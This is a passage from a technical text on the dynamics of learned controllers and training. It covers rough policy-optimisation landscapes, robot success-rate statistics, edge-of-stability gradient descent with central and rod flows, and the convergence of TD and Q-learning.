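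Sensitivity to the state carries over to the policy's parameters, since a small change in a weight also nudges the trajectory. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, work out when this makes the total cost a rough function of the weights. A difference between two trajectories grows like e^(λk), and discounting shrinks its contribution like γ^k. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting wins and the cost changes at most in proportion to the change. If λ is above −ln γ, their theorem guarantees only

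|change in cost| ≤ C·|change in weights|^α, with α = −ln γ/λ.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, well below most of the exponents that Young and Pugeault measured for walkers. With λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so making the change in the weights a thousand times smaller is guaranteed only to halve the change in cost.

One of their examples shows how bad it can get. The state doubles at every step until it reaches a limit of 1, and the stage cost is |x|. Starting exactly at 0 costs nothing. Starting a millionth away costs about 83, out of a possible 100, because the state needs only 20 steps to reach the limit. (This loop is not chaotic. An unstable equilibrium is enough to make λ positive.)

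The theorem limits how much smoothness is guaranteed, but it does not prove that the cost is rough in any given case. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost is smooth whatever the trajectories do. The evidence for roughness comes from their experiments. Along a line in weight space, the cost of a pendulum controller was smooth. For the acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, they estimated α at 0.43 for γ = 0.9, and the curve became more ragged as γ approached 1. A hopping robot's cost was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8 and looked non-differentiable at 0.99. All these networks had random weights, so the plots apply to the start of training.

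*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that, during training, popular algorithms pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. A policy's measured reward may therefore be a poor predictor of its reward after one more update, even if the linearised model barely changes.

### Success rates as evidence

Most learned robot controllers are reported with a success rate, without a proof or an exponent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), for example, each language model controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task for five episodes, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

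In a test by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, the same model completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its predecessor had completed 19.6% two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Reliability is also improving quickly. Across the five benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leading policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026 and on 43% by November.

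These numbers measure things that no stability proof in the literature covers. Spreading out a T-shirt involves cameras, cloth and fingers, for which nobody has usable equations, and the flat shirt is not an equilibrium of a closed-loop system whose dynamics are known. Even with a proof that the arm's joints converge to their commanded angles, the robot could fail at the task on every attempt.

A measured success rate is only a statistical estimate. If the trials are independent, 61 successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 51% to 70%. Ten successes in ten scenes of one task rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26%, and thirty in thirty rule out those above about 10%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A success rate also applies only to the scenes and controller tested. Before GPT-6.2 Astra,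 the XDOF test had recorded 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task without a success, which was good evidence about the earlier models but no evidence about Astra.

The success rate also measures the whole stack of controllers together. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In the second setup, the pretrained controller has a definite target at each moment, so one can try to prove that it reaches that target. Trials can then measure how often the language model's commands accomplish the task.

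Outcome rates are more necessary when trajectories are sensitive to their starting conditions. If two starts that no sensor can tell apart end differently, the outcome of a single run is close to chance, and only the frequency of each outcome over many runs describes the controller fairly.

### Where the gap comes from

The departures from the linear model in this section have five sources, and different methods deal with them.

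| Source | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the equilibrium | A slope that holds only near the target, as in policy B | A Lyapunov function checked over a whole region |
| Saturation | Policy A's cost of 17.5 from 1.9, against a predicted 3.6 | A verifier with the limit in its plant model, or sector bounds that hold locally |
| Contact and switching | A foot striking the ground | One V that decreases in every mode; for a steady gait, a model from stride to stride |
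| Unmodelled state | A delay, a flexible joint, a network's memory | Adding the state to the model, or bounding its effect as a disturbance or a gain |
| A cost that stability ignores | Cassie's model settling at 61% of the sideways command | A cost certificate such as an LMI, a statistical bound, or fresh trials |

Contact is hard because the equations change at each footfall and velocities jump on impact, so no single matrix describes a full stride. For walking, engineers can record the state once per stride, such as whenever the left foot lands. A steady gait is then an equilibrium of the map from one stride to the next, and the indirect method applies to that map. The conclusion again holds only near the steady gait, and a stumble may start outside that region. Li and colleagues mention this stride-to-stride approach for Cassie but fit a continuous-time model instead. Many simulators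 also end a training episode when the robot falls, and *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that this adds further discontinuities to the learning problem.

Unmodelled state can reverse a comparison between two controllers. Suppose that measurements reach policies A and C one step late. Near the target, policy A now gives x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − 1.5x(k−1), whose eigenvalues have absolute value 1.22, so the loop is unstable. The gentler policy C gives x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − 0.6x(k−1), whose eigenvalues have absolute value 0.77, so its loop is stable. The original linear models, which left out the delay, had eigenvalues of 0 for A and 0.9 for C, so A looked better. Once the delay is known, the model is easy to correct by adding the previous measurement to the state.

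*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that networks with memory, trained on mazes and video games, settle into repeating cycles of their internal state. When the experimenters disturbed only that internal state, it could wander for a long time in two of the games before approaching a stable pattern again. A linear model from current measurement to current input would not capture these excursions.

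## Gradient descent as a dynamical system, and training beyond its linear stability limit

The controllers examined so far had fixed weights. During training, the weights are themselves the state of a dynamical system, and gradient descent is its update law:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·∇L(w(t)).

Here w is the vector of all the weights, L is the training loss, and η is the learning rate, or step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The equilibria of gradient descent are the points where the gradient is zero.

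### The limit at 2/η

The simplest loss is the parabola ½λw², with a single weight w and curvature λ. Its gradient is λw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The weight converges to zero if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and below 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step at η = 0.1 | What w does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Approaches zero slowly from one side |
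| 10 | 0 | Reaches zero in one step |
| 19 | −0.9 | Alternates in sign and shrinks |
| 20 | −1 | Alternates in sign forever |
| 21 | −1.1 | Alternates in sign and grows by 10% per step |

With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix H, the Hessian, and near a minimum each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by I − ηH. The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of H, and each component behaves like the single weight above. Gradient descent is therefore locally stable if the largest eigenvalue of H, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. A single direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to make it diverge, even if all the others are flat. Lippi's condition for learning during operation was the same limit.

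H is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the linearised system cannot grow transiently when its eigenvalues indicate stability. In this respect the linear model is more reliable than that of a control loop.

### Optimisers as feedback systems

Most optimisers have a memory. The heavy-ball method keeps a running average m of past gradients, called the momentum:

m(t+1) = β·m(t) + (1 − β)·∇L(w(t))

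w(t+1) = w(t) − η·m(t+1).

Gradient descent with momentum can be written as a feedback loop between two parts. A linear system stores the weights w and momentum m, receives a gradient g and returns the next w. The loss receives w and returns g = ∇L(w). A linear plant with a neural controller has the same structure, with the network in place of the gradient.

On a parabola, the gradient g equals λw, so the loop is linear and its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. The limit on λ rises from 2/η to (2/η)·(1 + β)/(1 − β). With β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, it rises from 20 to 380. Under a steady gradient, the average m settles at that gradient, so the method still moves along gentle slopes as fast as plain gradient descent.

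For losses that are not parabolas, quadratic constraints can replace the eigenvalues. Suppose that the curvature lies between 1 and 10 everywhere, and let e be the distance vector from the minimum to w. Then

(g − e)·(10e − g) ≥ 0,

which is a sector bound like the ones used earlier for neurons. For η = 0.1, direct expansion gives

‖e − 0.1g‖² − 0.81·‖e‖² + 0.02·(g − e)·(10e − g) = −0.01·‖g − e‖².

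The vector e − 0.1g is the error after the next step. As in the proof for neurons, dropping the sector term shows that each step shrinks the error to at most 0.9 times its previous size. The proof covers every loss with these curvature bounds. For momentum methods, V must also depend on m, and a solver finds V by solving an LMI. Lessard, Recht and Packard set out this approach for optimisers in 2016, using integral quadratic constraints from control theory.

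They also found an example showing that the eigenvalues are not enough to guarantee convergence. With β = 4/9 and η = 0.2, both eigenvalues of the heavy-ball loop have absolute value 2/3 on every parabola with curvature between 1 and 25, so the method converges quickly. The loss in their example has gradient 25w for w below 1, w + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25w − 24 above 2. Its curvature is always 1 or 25, and its only minimum is at zero. Yet with the same β and η, the heavy-ball method can cycle forever through 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss for every η below 2/25.

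### Networks that train past the limit

These proofs assume a known bound on the curvature, and the engineer chooses a learning rate small enough for that bound. For neural networks, no such bound is known in advance, and the curvature changes during training.

In 2021 Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. The sharpness typically rose until it reached 2/η, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. It then stayed at or slightly above that value for much of the remaining training, while the loss kept falling over the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. Classical theory could not explain it because it only guarantees progress when the sharpness stays below 2/η.

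*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows one such run. A vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, learns part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with η = 0.01. The sharpness reaches the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then start to oscillate with growing amplitude along the steepest direction, and the loss begins to rise, as the linear model predicts. After that, the sharpness drops below 200, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness starts to climb again, whereas the linear model predicts that the oscillation will keep growing until training diverges.

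### Self-stabilisation in two variables

A loss with two weights reproduces the rescue. Let L = ½vw², so that v is the curvature in the direction of w, and v is also a weight that gradient descent can change. With η = 0.1, the updates are

w(t+1) = (1 − 0.1·v(t))·w(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.05·w(t)².

If gradient descent starts at v = 21 and w = 1 and v is held fixed, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so w diverges. In the full system, the oscillation of w lowers v, and larger oscillations lower it faster.

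| Step | w with v frozen | w | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21.00 | 10.5 |
| 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 20.95 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 20.89 | 15.2 |
| 5 | −1.61 | −1.52 | 20.63 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.82 | 19.92 | 33.1 |
| 15 | −4.18 | −1.48 | 19.16 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 0.86 | 18.78 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 17.45 | 0.21 | 18.63 | 0.4 |

The curvature drops below 20 at step 10, when the loss peaks at more than three times its starting value. Then w shrinks, and the system settles at w = 0 and v = 18.62. Someone who saw only the first ten steps could reasonably conclude that the run was failing.

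Gradient descent recovers from this instability only if it starts within a region of attraction. From v = 21 and w = 20, the second step makes v negative. The loss has no lower bound for negative v, and the weights diverge.

In 2023 Damian, Nichani and Lee showed that the same thing happens on general losses. Let the weights be a distance x from a central point w̄ along the steepest direction u, and write S for the sharpness. Expanding the loss to third order, one order further than usual, gives

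∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S.

The term x·S·u changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The term ½x²·∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. In the two-weight example, this term gives exactly the reduction of 0.05w² in v.

The example omits progressive sharpening, so it reaches the edge only once. Adding −½v to the loss supplies the sharpening by raising v by an extra 0.05 at each step. From w = 1 and v = 20, w then alternates between 1 and −1 forever while v stays at 20. From a nearby start, v rises and falls around 20. When v is above 20, the oscillation in w grows until it pushes v back down, and when v is below 20, the oscillation shrinks until v can rise again.

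### The central flow

An exact description of such a path is complicated, but its average is much smoother. The usual smooth model is gradient flow, dw/dt = −η∇L(w), which is gradient descent with the jumps removed. It has no oscillation and therefore no sharpness limit, so it follows a different path once training reaches the edge. Cohen and colleagues replace it with what they call the central flow, which describes the time-averaged weights w̄:

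dw̄/dt = −η·[∇L(w̄) + ½σ²·∇S(w̄)].

σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness S is below 2/η, and when S reaches 2/η it takes the value that just prevents S from rising further. The central flow is thus gradient flow constrained to the set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η. When several directions reach the limit together, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, and a small optimisation problem determines it at each moment.

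In the two-weight example with the added −½v term, the flow raises v by 0.05 per step until v reaches 20, then holds it there with σ² = 1, which matches the alternation between 1 and −1.

Under the flow, the average loss during training is the loss at w̄ plus σ²/η, the extra loss from bouncing between the valley walls. The loss at w̄ falls steadily, even when the measured loss spikes. Cohen and colleagues derive similar flows for RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. These flows show that the oscillations steer training towards flatter regions, where RMSProp can take larger steps.

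The derivation is informal. It assumes that a local average exists and that the sharpness stays at the limit, and experiments support both assumptions. The flows predicted the smoothed loss curves of both optimisers over long runs across a range of practical architectures.

### Following the oscillation itself

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it cannot show the sharpness overshooting this value when training first reaches the edge of stability. Two models from 2026 include a separate equation for the oscillation.

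Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a rod with midpoint w̄ and half-length vector δ. Gradient descent moves the midpoint by the average of the gradients at the two ends, with no approximation. The vector δ flips sign at every step, but the matrix δδᵀ does not, so the matrix can follow a smooth equation. Replacing the exact differences with smooth equations is an approximation, and Regis and Chewi apply a standard correction from numerical analysis to the midpoint only.

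The equations can be solved for losses with one weight. For a quadratic loss, they give the correct stability limit on the curvature, 2/η. For the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, whose curvature decreases away from w = 0, the rod settles at a squared half-length of (S − 2/η)/Q when S is above 2/η. With S = 21, Q = 1 and η = 0.1, the squared half-length is 1, which matches gradient descent's alternation between w = 1 and w = −1.

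*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) shows on a small network that if the original Rod Flow starts before training reaches the edge of stability, it lets the sharpness drift far past 2/η, just as gradient flow does. This happens because its growth term depends on the full gradients at the ends of the rod. Before the oscillation has grown, those gradients consist mostly of the ordinary downhill slope, which is the same at both ends. The rod therefore settles at a length set by that slope and does not respond when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

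Marion's Edge Flow tracks the midpoint, a direction u and a half-length x. The direction turns towards the steepest one, and the half-length obeys

dx/dt = (ηS − 2)·x,

with one unit of time per training step. An oscillation therefore grows exponentially above the limit and shrinks below it, and self-stabilisation follows from the equations without a constraint. Marion presents the derivation as intuitive, neglects some higher-order terms and leaves the exact conditions for it open.

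An oscillation must start at a nonzero size to grow exponentially. At 10% per step, an oscillation of size 10⁻⁸ takes 193 steps to reach 1, and the sharpness can keep rising in the meantime. Marion sets a minimum size for x for this reason. Real training also has a minimum, which a later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), traces to the rounding of stored weights. In their runs, rounding left an oscillation of about 10⁻⁸. Rounding therefore partly determines how soon self-stabilisation starts.

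Marion also used the model to study the loss spikes at the onset. On a small network, simulating Edge Flow with eight substeps per training step suppressed the spike but left the stabilisation intact. At η = 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, while a version with four substeps stayed stable, though it too failed at about η = 0.5. Marion suggests that smaller steps near the onset, or a little noise along the steepest direction, could prevent spikes in large training runs, but has not tried this at scale.

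### Three timescales

The models differ because they average over different lengths of time. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes this precise for a loss of the form g + εh. The function g is a steep valley with a flat floor, h is a gentle slope along the floor, and ε is a small number. Three processes then separate:

- The weights jump from one valley wall to the other at every step.
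- The oscillation and the sharpness go through a self-stabilisation cycle over a time proportional to 1/√ε.
- The midpoint drifts along the valley over a time proportional to 1/ε.

If ε is one ten-thousandth, these times are on the order of 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, gradient descent follows the central flow, and the cycles appear as a correction of size √ε. This was the first account of a limit in which the central flow is exact. The usual limit, in which the learning rate goes to zero, doesn't help because 2/η grows so large that training never reaches it.

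Berthier presents his conclusions as well-supported conjectures because the method matches terms order by order without bounding what it leaves out. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, an assumption that can fail. In one of his examples, the slope h does not push the weights across the valley. The oscillation becomes exponentially small as the sharpness rises to 2/η, the sharpness then climbs well past that limit, and the eventual correction is so large that the run diverges. Adding a slight push across the valley prevents this.

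The analysis also explains why the cycles fade in some runs and persist in others. In the two-weight example with −½v, small swings of v around 20 grow by about 0.5% per step. Berthier adds a cubic term, ½ζw³, and finds that the swings die out if ζ² is above 2/9. Neural networks seem to damp the swings consistently when only one direction is at the limit, but nobody knows which feature of their loss is responsible. With two or more directions at the limit, the equations generally have no steady state, so the swings continue.

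The unification by Regis and Chewi derives both kinds of flow from a single function of two consecutive sets of weights, the edge coupling, which Litman had introduced earlier in 2026:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The function's gradient is zero exactly when a step from w lands on w′ and a step from w′ lands back on w. Such points are either ordinary equilibria, where w and w′ coincide, or two-step cycles. Descending this function in the midpoint and ascending it in δ gives a new Rod Flow. In this flow, the growth of δ depends only on the difference between the gradients at the two ends, so the downhill slope they share cancels. This removes the fault that Marion found.

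The central flow is then the new Rod Flow averaged over the self-stabilisation cycle. When two directions are at the limit, the rod points along one line at a time but swings between the two directions. Regis and Chewi checked this on a network by averaging the rod's matrix over increasingly long windows. The normalised distance between the averaged matrix and the central flow's covariance matrix fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

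### How closely the flows track real training

The experiments cover several architectures, but all the networks are small. Every test in the table used full-batch training.

| Test | Networks and number of weights | Training examples | Steps compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rod Flow (Regis and Chewi) | Fully connected, 156,710; convolutional, 5,938; transformer, 492,273 | 1,000 images or sentences | 4,000, after at least 20,000 steps of warm-up |
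| Edge Flow (Marion) | Convolutional, 544,000; residual, 293,000; vision transformer, 661,000 | 1,000 images | 2,000 to 4,500, from the start |
| New Rod Flow and others (Regis and Chewi) | Fully connected, 156,710; convolutional, 30,634; vision transformer, 153,322 | 5,000 images | 4,000 around the onset; 2,000 for the vision transformer |

The original Rod Flow started only after training had settled at the edge of stability. Under those conditions, both it and the central flow stayed orders of magnitude closer to the real weights than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was closer than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat farther away on the other two. It was also 6.5 to 17 times faster to compute than the central flow.

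Edge Flow ran from the first step with two loss functions. It reproduced the sharpness's overshoot and fading swings, which the central flow misses, but the swings often had the wrong timing or size. In the one configuration with both flows, they stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent, so they seem to share a source of error that a better equation for the oscillation does not remove. Once several directions had reached the edge, the sharpness under gradient descent settled somewhat above 2/η, and Edge Flow reproduced only part of this excess.

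The unification paper compares the flows most directly. For plain gradient descent, every flow designed for the edge of stability stayed more than ten times closer to the midpoint of the real steps than gradient flow did. The new Rod Flow was three to four times closer than the next best on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On the vision transformer, the flows designed for the edge were within a factor of two of each other, with the central flow slightly ahead. Part of Rod Flow's advantage may come from measuring closeness to the midpoint, which still contains the self-stabilisation swings that the central flow averages away by design.

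Accuracy declines as more directions reach the limit. On the fully connected network, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit, then roughly doubled when a third did. Both flows' errors still stayed below a tenth of gradient flow's.

Regis and Chewi also tested Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling of each weight. With β = 0.9, the usual setting in practice, the sharpness measured in Adam's rescaled coordinates hovered around 38/η, the heavy-ball limit. On two of the networks, the new Rod Flow stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the weights than a smooth model without oscillation did, and on the convolutional network it stayed about six times closer. The central flow was 10% to 40% further from the weights than the new Rod Flow. The original Rod Flow for Adam had failed at this value of β.

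### Stochastic training, larger networks and behaviour

Most networks train on a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the gradient noisy. Experiments, including work by Andreyev and Beneventano in 2024, have found similar edge-of-stability behaviour in that setting. The new flows do not yet cover small-batch training, which Regis and Chewi still listed as future work in November 2026. Existing models of noisy training reduce to plain gradient flow when the batch contains every training example, so they do not capture the edge-of-stability behaviour that the new flows describe in that case.

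The other large gap is that the tests used only small networks and data sets. The largest network in the table has 661,000 weights, and its data set has 1,000 images. Nothing in the equations depends on the number of weights, but larger networks may have many more directions at the stability limit, and the error grew when even a second direction reached it. No one has proved a bound on the distance between any of these flows and gradient descent on a neural network.

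The flows also cannot be used to predict a training run in advance, because simulating them requires gradients of the actual loss throughout and takes more computation than training itself. At its coarsest setting, Edge Flow takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. The flows also do not explain progressive sharpening. They are defined for a given loss and describe what happens if its sharpness rises, but not why it rises.

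They predict a path through weight space, which determines the loss, the sharpness and the size of the gradient. In principle, it also determines how the network responds to any input, but there is little direct evidence on whether these predicted responses are accurate. Marion compared the four outputs of each network on one fixed test image, and Edge Flow tracked them throughout training. This tests more than the loss, but a single image can't show whether the predicted network would agree with the real one on unusual inputs.

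None of these experiments trained a controller, which would be a harder test because each of its outputs affects its later inputs. Two sets of weights that give nearly the same output on every image could still steer a walking robot along different trajectories, as the sensitive policies in the previous section did. The experiments also all used a fixed data set, whereas a reinforcement learner's training data change whenever its weights change.

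## Reinforcement learning and adaptive control as learning dynamics in a loop

Unlike gradient descent on a fixed data set, reinforcement learning has to deal with changing data and noisy updates. The updates are noisy because each one relies on whatever the plant has just done. This noise is easier to handle than the changing data, and a method developed from the 1950s onwards deals with much of it.

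### The average flow behind a noisy update

Many learning rules have the form

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·H(θ(n), Y(n+1)),

where Y is the latest sample, such as a state, a reward and the next state. Let h(θ) be the average of H over the samples. The differential-equation method compares the updates with the smooth flow dθ/dt = h(θ). *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the update as Euler's method for solving this equation, with noise in the measurements of h.

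Small steps work because drift accumulates faster than noise. With a constant step α, 1/α updates advance the flow by one unit of time. Over those updates, the drift adds up to about h, while independent noise of size σ adds up to σ√α. The accumulated noise is 0.1σ for α = 0.01 and 0.01σ for α = 0.0001.

To remove the noise altogether, the step sizes have to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, the updates would cover only a finite amount of the flow's time and stop short of its equilibrium. The common choice α(n) = 1/n barely meets this condition, since its sum grows so slowly that a million updates cover about 14 units of the flow's time.

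The comparison fails if θ grows without bound, so a proof must first rule that out. Borkar and Meyn did this in 2000 by studying the flow at very large θ. They define h∞(θ) as the limit of h(cθ)/c as c grows, which removes every constant term. If the flow dθ/dt = h∞(θ) converges to zero from every starting point, θ stays bounded with probability one. For a linear rule with h(θ) = b − Aθ, this convergence requires every eigenvalue of A to have a positive real part.

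The Borkar–Meyn theorem assumes independent samples, but each state of a plant depends on the one before. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the theorem to samples from a Markov chain, which allows this dependence. The update function H must not change too steeply with the parameters θ, and averages along the run must converge fast enough. The parameters then converge to a bounded set that the flow of the averaged ODE never leaves. If the flow has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, this set is a single point.

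The update has to be stable only on average. Suppose it is θ ← θ − αAθ, where A is 3 or −1 with equal probability. With α = 0.1, half of the updates enlarge θ by 10% and half shrink it by 30%, so θ goes to zero. An earlier extension to Markov chains required a condition on individual samples that excludes cases like this one. Liu and colleagues know of no standard reinforcement learning algorithm to which anyone has applied that extension.

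### Temporal-difference learning

The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards under a given policy. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates it from one transition at a time, by comparing the estimate at a state with the reward plus the estimate at the next state. In the linear case each state s has a list of features φ(s), the estimate is θᵀφ(s), and the update is

θ ← θ + α·[R + γ·θᵀφ(s′) − θᵀφ(s)]·φ(s),

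with R the reward and s′ the next state. The average update is b − Aθ, where A is the average of φ(s)·(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ.

This update is not gradient descent on any loss, because it omits the gradient of the target R + γθᵀφ(s′), which also depends on θ. The matrix A is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex. The step-size limit of 2/λ from the previous section becomes 2·Re(λ)/|λ|² for each eigenvalue λ.

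Stability depends on where the transitions come from. Let e be the distance vector from the equilibrium A⁻¹b to θ, and let v(s) = eᵀφ(s) be the resulting error at state s. Along the average flow,

d/dt ½‖e‖² = −E[v(s)²] + γ·E[v(s)·v(s′)].

Now suppose that the plant runs under the policy whose value the learner is estimating, and that it has settled into its long-run distribution of states. This is on-policy learning. The next state s′ then has the same distribution as s, so E[v(s′)²] = E[v(s)²]. From 2v(s)v(s′) ≤ v(s)² + v(s′)² it follows that

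d/dt ½‖e‖² ≤ −(1 − γ)·E[v(s)²].

If the features are linearly independent, any nonzero e makes v nonzero in at least one state, so the right-hand side is negative. So ½‖e‖² is a Lyapunov function for the learner, and on-policy TD learning is stable for every γ below 1. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) reaches the same conclusion from the column sums of a matrix.

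The average flow leaves out sampling noise. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, with no reward and γ close to 1. Its value is about 1, but each sample pulls the estimate towards 0 or 2. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23, even though the average flow converges to the exact value.

Bordelon, Masset and colleagues calculated the typical error curve with this noise included in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that the noise makes the error level off at a plateau, which reducing the learning rate over time can lower. Their derivation assumes many Gaussian features and large batches, but the resulting formula matched simulations on small problems even with one trajectory per update. Their policy was fixed, so the learner did not influence its own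 data.

### One weight, two states

Off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. This is useful because the data can come from old logs or cautious experiments, but the step of the proof that requires s′ to have the same distribution as s no longer holds.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the danger with a single weight w. One state has the feature 1 and another has the feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. A transition leads from the first to the second with zero reward. The update is

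w ← w + α·(γ·2w − w)·1 = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]·w.

If the learner updates only on this transition, w shrinks when γ is below 0.5 and grows without limit when γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so a weight of 10 exceeds 20,000 after 100 updates, although the correct weight is zero. A smaller α only slows the growth, because the average flow is unstable.

On-policy data would correct this because it would also include transitions from the second state, where the zero reward would lower the high estimate. In the full example, the policy being evaluated always moves right, which takes the plant to the second state and keeps it there. Each update from the second state multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ), which shrinks w for small α.

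What matters is the mixture. If a fraction p of the updates start in the first state, then

A = p·(1 − 2γ) + (1 − p)·4·(1 − γ),

which for γ = 0.9 is 0.4 − 1.2p. Learning is unstable once p exceeds one third. Under the policy being evaluated, p falls to zero. Sutton and colleagues let the data come from a policy that moves left and right at random, which makes p one half and A = −0.2. In their example with w = 10 and α = 0.1, an update from the first state adds 1.6 and one from the second subtracts only 0.8. (They double each update that follows a move to the right, to make up for the moves to the left, which they discard.)

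Their remedy, emphatic TD learning, changes the mixture by multiplying each update by a running number F:

F(t) = 1 + γ·ρ(t−1)·F(t−1),

where ρ is the probability of the last action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that acted. On average this weights each state by how often the evaluated policy would visit it after taking over from the other. In the example the weights are 0.5 and 9.5, so p drops to 0.05 and A rises to 3.4.

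The theorem covers every such pair of policies with linear features, provided the acting policy has some chance of taking every action the other policy would take. However, it describes only average behavior. In this example, γ²·E[ρ²] is 1.62, so the variance of F grows without bound. Liu and colleagues designed their assumptions to cover off-policy algorithms whose running weights have an unbounded second moment, but training that eventually converges can still be slow or erratic. Gradient-TD methods are also stable off-policy, but they require a second set of weights with its own step size.

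### Q-learning as a switching system

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition it changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[R + γ·max over u of Q(s′, u) − Q(s, a)].

Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of which action is taken next. Taking this maximum also makes the update rule nonlinear. The rule is linear as long as the same actions have the highest estimated values, and it switches to a different linear rule when those actions change.

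Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, makes this exact. At each state, the error in the maximum lies between the smallest and the largest error of the individual actions, so it is a weighted average of them. For example, if the true values are 10 and 0 and the table holds 4 and 6, the errors are −6 and 6. The maximum is off by 6 − 10 = −4, which is five sixths of −6 plus one sixth of 6. With e the error of the whole table, the average update is therefore

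e(k+1) = M·e(k), with M = I − αD + αγDPΠ.

Here D holds the share of updates that each state-action pair receives, P holds the transition probabilities, and Π holds the averaging weights, which change as the table changes.

Switching between stable linear rules can be unstable, as with the two-unit ReLU controller earlier, but this can't happen with the table. For α between 0 and 1, no entry of M is negative, and each row adds up to at most 1 − α·d·(1 − γ), where d is the smallest share in D. The largest error in the table therefore shrinks by at least this factor on average, whatever the weights in Π. This largest error is a common Lyapunov function for all the modes, provided the learner keeps updating every state and action.

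This simple bound on the rate often overstates how slowly the error shrinks. The exact worst case is the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth per step over every order of switching. Computing it is intractable for general families of matrices. Lee proves that for tabular Q-learning it equals the largest spectral radius among the matrices for deterministic policies, and that linear programs can find it without listing those policies. In a test with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the exact rate is 0.9954 per step and the simple bound is 0.9970. The error halves in about 150 updates at the exact rate, compared with about 231 at the bound.

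With features in place of a table, M can have negative entries and the argument fails. Lee and Lim (2026) still use the joint spectral radius as a test in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. If it is below 1, the equation for the weights has exactly one solution and the average update converges to it exponentially. Otherwise a solution may not exist. The test also covers switching orders that the learner never produces, so a learner that fails it may still converge.

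Two examples, each with one action and zero reward, show that the learning rule matters as much as the features. In the first, a single state has feature value 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the average Q-learning update multiplies the weight by 1 − 10α. With α = 0.5 this factor is −4 and the weight diverges, but it would converge with any positive α below 0.2. Projected value iteration, which fully refits the weights to the current targets at each step, multiplies the weight by 0.9 and converges. In the second example, with feature values 1 and −10, the full refit multiplies the weight by about −4 and diverges, while Q-learning with α = 0.1 reaches the solution in one step.

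### A learner that controls the plant

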